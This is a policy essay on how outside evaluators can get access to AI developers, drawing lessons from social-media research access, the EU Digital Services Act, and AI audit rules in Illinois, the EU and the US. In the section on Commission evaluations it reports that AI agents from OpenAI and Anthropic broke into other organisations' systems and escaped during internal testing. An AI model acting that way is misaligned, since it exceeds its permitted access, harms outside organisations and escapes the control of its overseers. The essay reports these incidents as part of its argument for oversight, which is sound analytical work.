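As a fallback, Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators who are not embedded periodically review the findings, which takes even less staff time. If two reviewers spent a week on each quarterly report about each developer, the reviews would take 32 weeks of one person's time a year, and no team would have to leave. A reviewer who has not spent time with the developer's staff may notice that a report is too generous.

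But these reviewers work for the same organisation as the embedded team and depend on the same access. They also see mostly what that team chose to write down, so they can spot a weak argument more easily than an omission. A reviewer from a different evaluator would be more independent, especially if they examined a random sample of the evidence before reading the conclusions.

With only three qualified evaluators, rotating team members and bringing in an outside reviewer seems better than replacing the whole organisation every two years. The reviewer could come from the evaluator next in line. If the current evaluator later had to leave, its successor would already know part of the system.

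## Research access to social media, by permission and by law

Rotating evaluators works only if a company has to accept each new one. Researchers who study social media long had to rely on whatever the platforms chose to release, until a European law gave some of them a legal claim to data. Their experience is the closest precedent for AI evaluators because, unlike app makers and online sellers, they publish findings about the companies they depend on.

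### Errors in Facebook's data

Facebook, renamed Meta in 2021, grew warier of academics after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which data gathered for academic research was used in political advertising. Social Science One, an initiative led by Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford, tried to restore researchers' access on agreed terms. King and Persily announced a dataset on 38 million web links, each shared publicly on Facebook more than 100 times.

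In September 2021, Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given researchers left out American users with no detectable political leaning, about half of its users in the country. By then at least 110 researchers had received the data and dozens of papers had relied on it, according to Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. An outside researcher had found the error by comparing the dataset with another Facebook release. Some researchers told The Independent that they had lost months of work.

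Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on one of their own studies. In the flawed data, fake news received 10% of clicks on links in December 2018. The corrected figure was 7%, but it was 2.5% in a representative sample of Facebook users. Most of the remaining gap came from Facebook's disclosed rule of leaving out links with few public shares, because people are more likely to share fake news publicly. The rule distorted this result more than the accidental error did.

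The error made Facebook look worse than it was, so deliberate deception seems unlikely. But researchers could not have detected the error from the dataset alone. AI evaluators who rely on a developer's logs have the same problem. For example, Anthropic's search for security incidents missed a set of records.

### How permission ended

The Ad Observatory at New York University collected its own data through volunteers, who installed a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them. Two weeks before the 2020 presidential election, Facebook ordered the researchers to stop. It closed their accounts the following August, hours after they told the company they were studying disinformation and the January 6 attack on the US Capitol, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented them.

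The timing suggests retaliation, but Facebook had been objecting to the extension for a year. Writing for Facebook in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*, Clark (2021) said that the extension also collected data about people who had not installed it, and that the researchers had declined a more comprehensive official dataset. He also cited Facebook's privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. Samuel Levine, who then led the Commission's consumer protection bureau, replied that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research, and noted that Facebook had since corrected its claim.

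Facebook's privacy objection may have been both sincere and convenient. Because access depended on Facebook's permission, the researchers had no independent body they could ask to rule on the objection.

Researchers at Princeton University turned down Facebook's official access. Digiday's *Princeton researchers ditch Facebook political ad project* reports that Facebook's contract let it remove "Confidential Information" from their drafts, including information about its products and technology. The researchers wanted to study how the advertising system worked, so the clause might have covered their main findings. Facebook said that it had not rejected any paper in its reviews, but that excludes projects researchers abandoned because of the contract. OpenAI's right to ask Transluce to remove "other non-public information" is about as broad.

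Twitter, now X, had been more generous, letting academics collect its data free through an API, a connection that lets software request data automatically. In 2023 it ended free access and set the price of its enterprise service at $42,000 a month. *RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues, 2024) counted 33,306 studies that used Twitter data between 2006 and 2024. The number of studies per year had grown by a median of 25%, but it fell by 13% after the company began charging.

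If growth had continued at 25%, the number of studies would have been about 44% higher than it was. That gap probably overstates the immediate loss, since growth might have slowed anyway. But much of the research published in 2024 probably used data collected before the change, so the number may fall further.

*The Closure of the Twitter Academic API* (Bruns, 2024), a summary of a conference talk by Megan Brown, reports a survey of 168 research groups in which about 60% of projects had stalled, ended or moved to other platforms. More than half of the researchers had cancelled projects partly because they feared a lawsuit. Twitter's prices did not depend on what researchers had found, so they could not have kept their access affordable by softening their criticism.

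In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on its platforms, despite protests by researchers and nonprofits (Ortutay, 2024) and appeals from American lawmakers of both parties. CrowdTangle's users had little to withhold from Meta, whereas the booksellers who once made AbeBooks back down could withdraw books that it wanted to sell.

*Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown* (Iyer, 2024) reports a survey, taken before the closure, in which 32 of 36 respondents expected it to harm their work. Eleven had applied to use Meta's replacement, the Content Library, and four had succeeded. The survey was small and asked about expected harm, so it is weaker evidence than the fall in Twitter studies.

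CrowdTangle told its users that the Content Library would help Meta meet new regulatory requirements. A legal duty can therefore give a company a reason to replace a popular voluntary tool with one that researchers find less useful. An AI law that required only shallow access might similarly encourage Anthropic to reduce METR's existing access.

### Researchers with ties to the platforms

Companies that control data can also influence what researchers study. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for recent funding, collaboration or employment that linked the authors to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found such ties for 49% of the articles, though only 20% disclosed any. After adding editors' ties and an estimate for anonymous reviewers, they concluded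 that at most about one article in five was independent of industry.

The estimate for reviewers is based on only 82 named people, and an old grant from Google doesn't prove that anyone softened a finding about Facebook. The choice of topics is more revealing, because articles with industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms. Companies may have preferred research that directed attention to users' behaviour, or researchers who studied the platforms may have had less need of the companies' help.

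Only 21% of individual authors had ties, but those with six or more articles in these journals almost always did. The most prominent AI evaluators could also end up with such ties if the most important findings require a developer's cooperation.

### The Meta election studies

In 2020 Meta invited academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's American election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic team. King and Persily had recommended the pair to Meta, and Stroud and Tucker recruited fellow members of Social Science One, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*.

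Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. They controlled the study designs, the interpretation and the final wording, and every lead author was an academic. They did not need Facebook's approval to publish, as the journalist Kurt Wagner (2020) reported at the start of the project. Under the original rules, Meta's leaders would see the results only a few weeks before publication.

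Meta's researchers kept the raw data. The academics could check the code and watch Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen, but they could not work with individual users' data on their own computers. Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds. It also refused to let the academics invent and test new features.

Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) said that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's official observer, and spent more than 500 hours in meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model.

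Wagner told Hendrix (2023), in the interview *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that one team asked for data on who followed whom and thought Meta had said no. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that network data would have been possible. This may have been a misunderstanding, but former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully and were unlikely to volunteer anything else. An embedded AI evaluator could easily miss evidence in the same way if they didn't know what to ask for.

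Meta also guided the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended starting with experiments that changed users' feeds or had users leave the platforms, because they expected these to show the smallest effects. These experiments were also the quickest to analyse and suited leading journals, so the advice was reasonable. When the first four papers appeared in July 2023, many headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for political polarisation. *Science* objected to how Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, interpreted the findings, and Wagner agreed with the journal.

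The academics refused Meta's money but still did not get the raw data, and an independent fund would not have changed that. Because they refused, they paid for research assistants and a publicity firm from their own resources, which Wagner thought researchers in many other countries could not afford.

### Emergency changes during an experiment

One of the first papers, by Andrew Guess and colleagues, compared Facebook's usual algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020. The proportion of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed.

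During those three months, Meta made 63 temporary changes to the ranking to limit misinformation about election fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that the paper did not report these changes, so readers could mistake the effects of an emergency system for those of the normal one. Using a later release of the links dataset, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

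For a rough estimate, suppose the emergency changes caused the whole fall and began on election day, November 3, so they were in force for 51 of the experiment's 91 days. The ranked feed's advantage would then have been about 32% without the changes and about 22% if they had applied throughout. The ranked feed would still have shown less untrustworthy content in both cases. However, the two studies measured such content differently, and a surge in election misinformation could have affected the estimate.

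Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might produce different results, but readers could not have learned about the 63 changes from that general warning. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, two other authors from the project, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), later rejected a separate accusation that industry partners had controlled how the studies coded their variables, but agreed that companies have too much power over access to data. Their critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón et al* that relying on a platform's own classifications makes findings harder to replicate, and that none of the original papers had explicitly mentioned the emergency changes.

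An AI developer could also change a model's safeguards or monitoring during an evaluation, perhaps for a good reason. Its contract with the evaluator should therefore require a dated record of any changes.

Researchers can run some experiments without the platform's permission. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify hostile political posts and reordered the X feeds of 1,256 participants for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. This changed how participants felt about the opposing party. However, the method can change only what reaches the user's screen, much as an AI evaluator with an ordinary account can test only a model's public version.

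### How Article 40 works

The European Union's Digital Services Act sets its strictest rules for platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 gives researchers two ways to obtain their data. Since 2023, researchers have been able to apply directly to a platform for information that is already public. A second route, for non-public data, opened in October 2025. It works as follows:

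1. The researcher applies through an online portal, specifying the data and the risk to society that the project will study. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and promise to publish their results free of charge.
2. A national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, vets the researcher and the project. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. For many of the largest platforms, that country is Ireland.
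3. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a formal request.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for an amendment. It can argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative.
5. The coordinator decides on the amendment within another 15 days, and the platform must comply with the resulting request.

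The table compares these routes with the Meta election studies.

| | Meta election studies | Article 40, public data | Article 40, non-public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits researchers | Academic leaders whom Meta had accepted | Usually the platform | National coordinator |
| Who decides what data they get | Meta | The platform, within the law | Coordinator, after hearing objections |
| What the company can object to | Privacy and legal risks, new features | Whether the request meets the law's conditions | Missing data, security, confidentiality |

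### What the legal right has achieved

The first decisions on non-public data were due in late February 2026, about four months after the portal opened, according to *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025). No overall count of granted and refused requests seems to be public, so it is too early to say how often requests through the vetted route succeed.

The record on public data is longer and less encouraging. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months. Platforms have refused requests by arguing that a project would not study only the risks the law covers. Even successful applicants may not receive everything ordinary users can see, because platforms choose which types of posts and accounts their research tools include.

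Some platforms have given up part of this control. Meta (2025) announced in December that CASD, a French data centre, would independently review applications for access to Meta's Content Library. This makes it harder for Meta to exclude a critic, but Meta still decides what the library contains.

The vetted route also leaves room for argument. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither Article 40 nor its detailed rules define "data", so platforms can interpret it as ready-made collections of anonymous statistics. Researchers must also explain why they need particular data, sometimes without knowing what the company has. The rules require platforms to provide inventories of their data, but *Puppets or partners?* (2026) argues that the rules should also set a minimum range of data that every platform must offer.

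Researchers with an enforceable legal right to data can go to court instead of relying on a platform's permission. In early 2025, shortly before a federal election, a German court ordered X to share data with researchers, and X challenged the decision. Election research loses much of its value if the data arrives after people have voted, so a platform can benefit from the delay a dispute causes even if it eventually loses.

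The European Commission has also enforced the law against X, fining the company €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the Act (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to improve transparency and researchers' access, and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026). The deadline falls in January 2027, more than three years after the duty to share public data began. X is challenging the fine, and the US government has said it will support the challenge (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*).

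The end of voluntary access still matters outside the EU. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) asks who will be able to check whether Meta's promised protections for teenagers work. Boutopoulou works for a publicly funded taskforce on data access, and so has a professional interest in the answer, but someone outside Meta needs to check these protections.

### From social media to confidential AI

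Under Article 40, platforms no longer choose the vetted researchers, and a company that ignores its duties risks a fine. But the platforms still hold the data, know more about it than the researchers do and can benefit from delay. The law also does little to help researchers find an error like the one in Social Science One's dataset unless they can compare the data with another source.

The Digital Services Act already applies to one AI product, ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine in August 2026. According to Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, the Commission used this category because the Act has no separate one for AI services. The designation could help researchers study ChatGPT's effects on the public. It would not give them a general right to examine OpenAI's unreleased models or how its staff use them, because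 the law covers the public service.

If a law copied Article 40 for confidential AI systems, a developer could raise the trade secret objection to almost any request involving a model's design or training. Evaluators could sometimes get around the objection by publishing their conclusions without the secret evidence, as METR largely did in November. A company's secrets can include evidence that it is unsafe, so a regulator would need technical staff who could judge each objection.

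A developer could replace a model several times while an evaluator waited four months for a decision, though that wait might be acceptable for a study of past elections. Approving evaluators in advance and giving them continuing access would be faster, with a regulator settling disputes as they arise. The rule on commercial interests would probably also exclude some current evaluators, such as Accenture and Apollo.

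Social media researchers can sometimes check a platform's data against what users see, but the public never sees an unreleased AI model, so it is more important that developers keep copies and logs for later checks. An AI law could also adapt Article 40's inventories by requiring developers to list their internal models, safety tests and monitoring records, so that evaluators would know what to ask for.

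## Laws that require outside evaluation of AI

No law yet lets independent evaluators apply for access to an AI developer's confidential systems the way Article 40 lets researchers apply for social media data. But by December 2026, several laws and agreements covered outside evaluation in some form, and a few were compulsory.

| Rule | Compulsory? | Who chooses and pays the evaluator | Access promised | Penalty for refusing |
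|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | No, but following it is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act | Developer chooses; payment not specified | "Adequate" access, information and time | None in the Code itself |
| Evaluations by the European Commission | Yes, since August 2026 | Commission | What the Commission requests for the evaluation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
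| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from January 2028 | Developer | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| California and New York laws | No audit required | Developer, if it wants one | None | None |
| White House Accord | No | Developer | No detailed terms | None |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No | Federal government | Up to 30 days before release | None in the order |

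Unless a government does the evaluating, developers choose their evaluator and usually pay it, much as borrowers choose and pay rating agencies.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, but no developer needs an audit before January 1, 2028. The Act applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

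Each company must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to make a weapon that kills more than 50 people. Every year, an outside auditor assesses the company's internal controls and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the Act, including the duty to follow its own framework.

The auditor therefore mainly checks whether a company does what it promised. The auditor doesn't have to test whether a model is dangerous, and a company that promises little will find it easier to pass. For example, the framework must describe how the company uses outsiders to assess its models, but the Act sets no minimum for outside assessment. An accounting firm could do much of the auditing if it brought in people with technical knowledge of AI safety, so auditors should be easier to find than evaluators like METR.

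The Act forbids a company from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the results. Anthropic's investment in Goodfire would presumably rule Goodfire out as Anthropic's auditor. It's less clear whether Accenture would be ruled out, because the Act doesn't define "financial interest". The term might cover only shares and loans, or it might also cover a partnership like Accenture's to sell Claude.

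These rules resemble the old system in Gujarat that produced many false reports, except that Gujarat made audit firms rotate. An AI developer in Illinois can keep a lenient auditor indefinitely or replace a strict one after a year, and nobody has to recheck the auditor's work. The lead auditor does have to sign the report, which must describe the methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

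The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. But the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets, but they make it harder for the auditor to defend a disputed finding or for a second team to check it.

The Act doesn't mention interviews. It protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a danger to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not if they report it only to the auditor. An engineer in the position of the three researchers OpenAI fired would therefore be safer under the Act if they took a concern to the state attorney general rather than the auditor, although other whistleblower laws might also help.

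The company must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. It can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. These grounds are narrower than those in OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, which cover "other non-public information", since an embarrassing fact can be non-public without being a trade secret. But state officials normally receive the redacted version too, so they may be unable to tell whether a company has redacted too much.

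Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. For a hypothetical developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the largest penalty for a first violation would be 0.005% of that revenue, compared with 3% under the EU's rules. The Act penalises developers for not having the required audit but doesn't list obstructing an auditor as a separate violation. To penalise obstruction, the attorney general would have to argue that an audit done without the necessary documents was not the audit the Act requires.

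Illinois will also require large developers to pay a fee that covers the cost of running the law. The fee is similar to the one that pays for American audit inspectors, though smaller, but Illinois has not assigned any agency to inspect AI auditors.

The law may change before the first audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers. The Act also lets a company comply by following a federal law instead, if the state finds that law's audit and reporting rules at least equivalent to the Act's.

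### California and New York

California and New York both have laws on catastrophic risks from AI, but neither state requires an audit. California's law makes large developers disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. This disclosure could still be useful because it makes a missing evaluation harder to overlook.

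The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature originally passed it, included an audit requirement. According to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026), the requirement was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry. Much of the technology industry also lobbied against the Illinois law, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a detailed way to do this. Developers can also show in other ways that they comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code that year, while Meta declined.

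Appendix 3.5 of the Code commits signatories to having qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, good information security and an agreement to protect confidential information. The developer appoints them, but the appendix doesn't specify who should pay them.

Its provisions on access are more generous. Under them, evaluators should get enough time, computing power and information, and 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Where appropriate, they should also be able to examine the model's internal calculations and test the version with the fewest safeguards. By comparison, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's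 Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

Developers that sign the Code also promise not to undermine outside tests by storing or analysing an evaluator's secret questions and the answers to them without the evaluator's permission. Evaluators can't easily check whether developers keep this promise.

Much depends on what counts as adequate. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access:

- With *black-box* access, evaluators send requests to the model and read its answers.
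- *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to different words.
- *White-box* access lets evaluators examine all the internal calculations and retrain the model.

The researchers think each level of access could be appropriate under the Code, depending on the model and its risks. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while white-box access would suit a model much more capable than its predecessors. Until the Commission gives clearer guidance, two developers could offer very different access and both argue that they followed the Code.

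### Two ways around the Code's requirement

A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that counts as a safe reference. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference on quick tests of relevant abilities, and the developer must know of no change that could materially increase the risk. This spares developers from paying for a full evaluation of every small update. But the developer makes the comparison itself, and it may miss differences that outside evaluators would often have found.

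The other exception applies if the developer searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator. A public call that stays open for 20 business days is one acceptable way to search. A developer that uses this exception must treat the lack of an outside evaluation as an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

This exception makes sense while evaluators are scarce, but it also weakens their bargaining position. If they all refused to work with a developer because its redaction terms were too broad, the developer might claim that it had searched and found nobody. It would then be exempt from the evaluation requirement, unless the Commission decided that the terms had made the search a sham.

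While the Code was still in draft, the European think tank interface proposed making outside assessment the default, with an exemption only if a four-week search for an assessor failed. It also wanted the EU's AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, to accredit assessors. The final Code has a similar search exception, but it also has the exception for similarly safe models and lets signatories choose evaluators without official accreditation.

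### When the Commission evaluates a model itself

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate the models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission request access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A developer that refuses access can be fined.

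This is the strongest form of mandated access in any of the rules, because the developer can't choose the evaluator, reward it with more work or shut it out. But it can be used only to investigate particular cases, such as when a developer's documents leave doubt about whether it has complied. It doesn't provide for regular visits, and evaluators can't invoke it themselves.

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The incidents soon led to the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules, as Euronews reported that October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). By December 6, the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies to its questions and could open formal investigations that month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

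Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Some argue that the Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during the companies' internal testing. If those lawyers are right, the Commission could have strong powers over models on sale but much weaker ones over unreleased models.

### The White House Accord

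The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a two-page set of voluntary commitments that President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on September 29, 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company sets up controls to monitor its models, an internal team checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The committee could help an auditor whose findings managers want to ignore. But none of the four layers includes making the reports public.

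Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duties, though its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

In early December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31. They also aim to have their board committees review compliance by the end of January. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and the public might learn nothing from the audit for a year or more.

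Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore satisfy it with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would benefit from a rule requiring accredited auditors, but the criticism is sound. Under the accord, Accenture might count as Anthropic's independent auditor even though it sells Anthropic's models to other businesses.

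OpenAI has already presented its four embedded assessments as a step under the accord. Companies like this may meet the deadline mostly by renaming work they have begun. Nvidia and SpaceX were not in METR's early 2026 pilot, so the commitment could change more for them.

### Governments as evaluators

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, can test AI models without taking developers' money. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

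On June 2, Trump signed an executive order creating a framework for the federal government to examine the most advanced models for national security risks before their release. Participation is voluntary, Newsday (2026) reported. The order encourages developers to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators 30 days of access before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Trump had postponed an earlier signing because of concerns that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

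An evaluation that takes 60 days can't be finished in 30, even if the evaluator is financially independent of the developer. The change between drafts shows that a government evaluator's access can shrink for reasons unrelated to what its staff need, though it doesn't prove that companies demanded the change.

The arrangement may be less voluntary than it sounds, because the government has other powers over AI companies. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

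A developer that knows the government can block its products has good reason to admit government evaluators. This solves part of the access problem, but the rules are not public. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump, on behalf of a coalition of advocacy groups, to release the framework. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Outsiders can't tell whether the government treats all developers alike or what it requires of them.

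An administration might discourage evaluators from reporting a serious danger because it wants its country's AI industry to lead, or welcome a harsh report because it dislikes a particular company. There is no public evidence that the Center has changed a finding for either reason, but officials can change its priorities. In 2025 they removed "safety" from its name and gave it a greater focus on national security and competitiveness.

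Government evaluators are also often not free to publish their findings, because some would help attackers or reveal state secrets, and their superiors decide what to release. An independent evaluator with a right to publish would therefore be useful even if a government tested every important model. The Commission can combine official access with independent judgement by appointing outside experts, although the AI Act lets it decide when to do so.

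### Safe harbours

All these rules concern invited or appointed evaluators. Anyone else can test a released model through an ordinary account, but a serious safety test often involves behaviour that the terms of service forbid, such as trying to trick a model into explaining how to make a weapon. The developer could sue the researcher or close their account, much as Facebook closed the accounts of the New York University researchers who studied its political ads.

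A *safe harbour* is a promise not to sue people or close their accounts if they test in good faith and follow agreed rules, such as reporting a dangerous flaw privately before publishing it. It has to cover both, because a researcher who is safe from a lawsuit can still lose access halfway through a study.

The idea of protecting outside researchers comes from computer security, where many companies promise not to sue researchers who report flaws responsibly, and the US Justice Department has its own safeguards for such research. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates called for similar protection. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) examined seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. Some rewarded people for finding security flaws, but few gave firm protection to those who studied other safety problems.

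The EU Code offers some independent evaluators a limited safe harbour. Signatories promise to give them free access to models after release, and not to retaliate against them for testing or publishing if the evaluators meet certain conditions, such as following an agreed process for disclosing flaws. Developers still select these evaluators, so the promise doesn't help a researcher they have turned down. The Illinois Act contains no such protection. In their September 2026 open letter on embedded evaluation, evaluators were still asking for protection from lawsuits.

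A safe harbour can't give evaluators access to an unreleased model. But it places little burden on developers, protects evaluators they would never invite, and would make it easier for a second team to check results that a developer had paid for.

### Objections to compulsory access

Giving evaluators deeper access creates security risks. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators can sometimes work out a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to words. Someone who can retrain a model or study its safeguards may learn how to defeat them. A dishonest evaluator could then use a version without safeguards to help plan a cyberattack.

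Developers can reduce these risks without keeping evaluators out. They can run the evaluator's analysis on their own computers and return only the results, so nobody outside holds a copy of the model. They can also give each evaluator a temporary account with access to only the necessary files, and log everything the evaluator does. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine such protections for remote evaluators in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*. Some more advanced methods are still awkward to use. Sealed areas on computer chips, for instance, can require all parties to be online at the same time.

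Embedded assessment can be safer than remote access because the most sensitive material never leaves the building, but evaluators may overhear or see things unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on embedded assessments, suggest supervising evaluators and keeping them physically apart from unrelated projects. Supervision needs limits, since a company escort at every interview would discourage employees from speaking freely.

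An evaluator who has worked at several developers may unintentionally carry trade secrets from one to another. Developers can use confidentiality agreements to punish someone for copying a document, but they can't make a person forget that a competitor tried a method and found that it failed. Rotating evaluators among developers would make this problem worse. A law could give evaluators access only to material relevant to safety, though someone other than the developer would have to settle disputes about what is relevant.

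Inspectors work on site in nuclear plants, banks, slaughterhouses and drug factories, all of which have information they want to keep from competitors. These examples show that regulators can protect secrets well enough for inspections to continue. They are less reassuring about AI models, because a competitor or criminal who stole a copy of a model's parameters could immediately use the whole product.

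Developers may also worry that evaluators will uncover misconduct and give courts or regulators evidence against them. Clear procedures can settle in advance what happens if a court demands an evaluator's notes. The public has an interest in learning about misconduct, so the risk of exposing it is a weak reason to refuse evaluation. A stronger objection is that companies might write less down if every internal document could become evidence, which would leave evaluators with poorer records.

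Outside evaluation takes up staff time at the developer. Employees have to prepare systems, answer questions and check drafts, and the people who know most about safety are usually busy. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact person would save some of this time. Four weeks of testing needn't delay a release by four weeks, because evaluators can start with earlier versions, as OpenAI let them do with o3. They would still need enough time with the final version to find out what had changed.

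Charnock and colleagues point out that developers often arrange outside assessments that no law requires, which suggests that the benefits can outweigh these costs. This is good evidence about the kinds of access developers have chosen to give, but weaker evidence about compulsory access, since a developer can currently choose the cheapest form, the most convenient time and an evaluator it trusts. The extra expense would probably be modest for a large company, but a small developer might struggle. The Illinois law avoids this by exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue, while the EU Code lets smaller signatories ask the AI Office for help.
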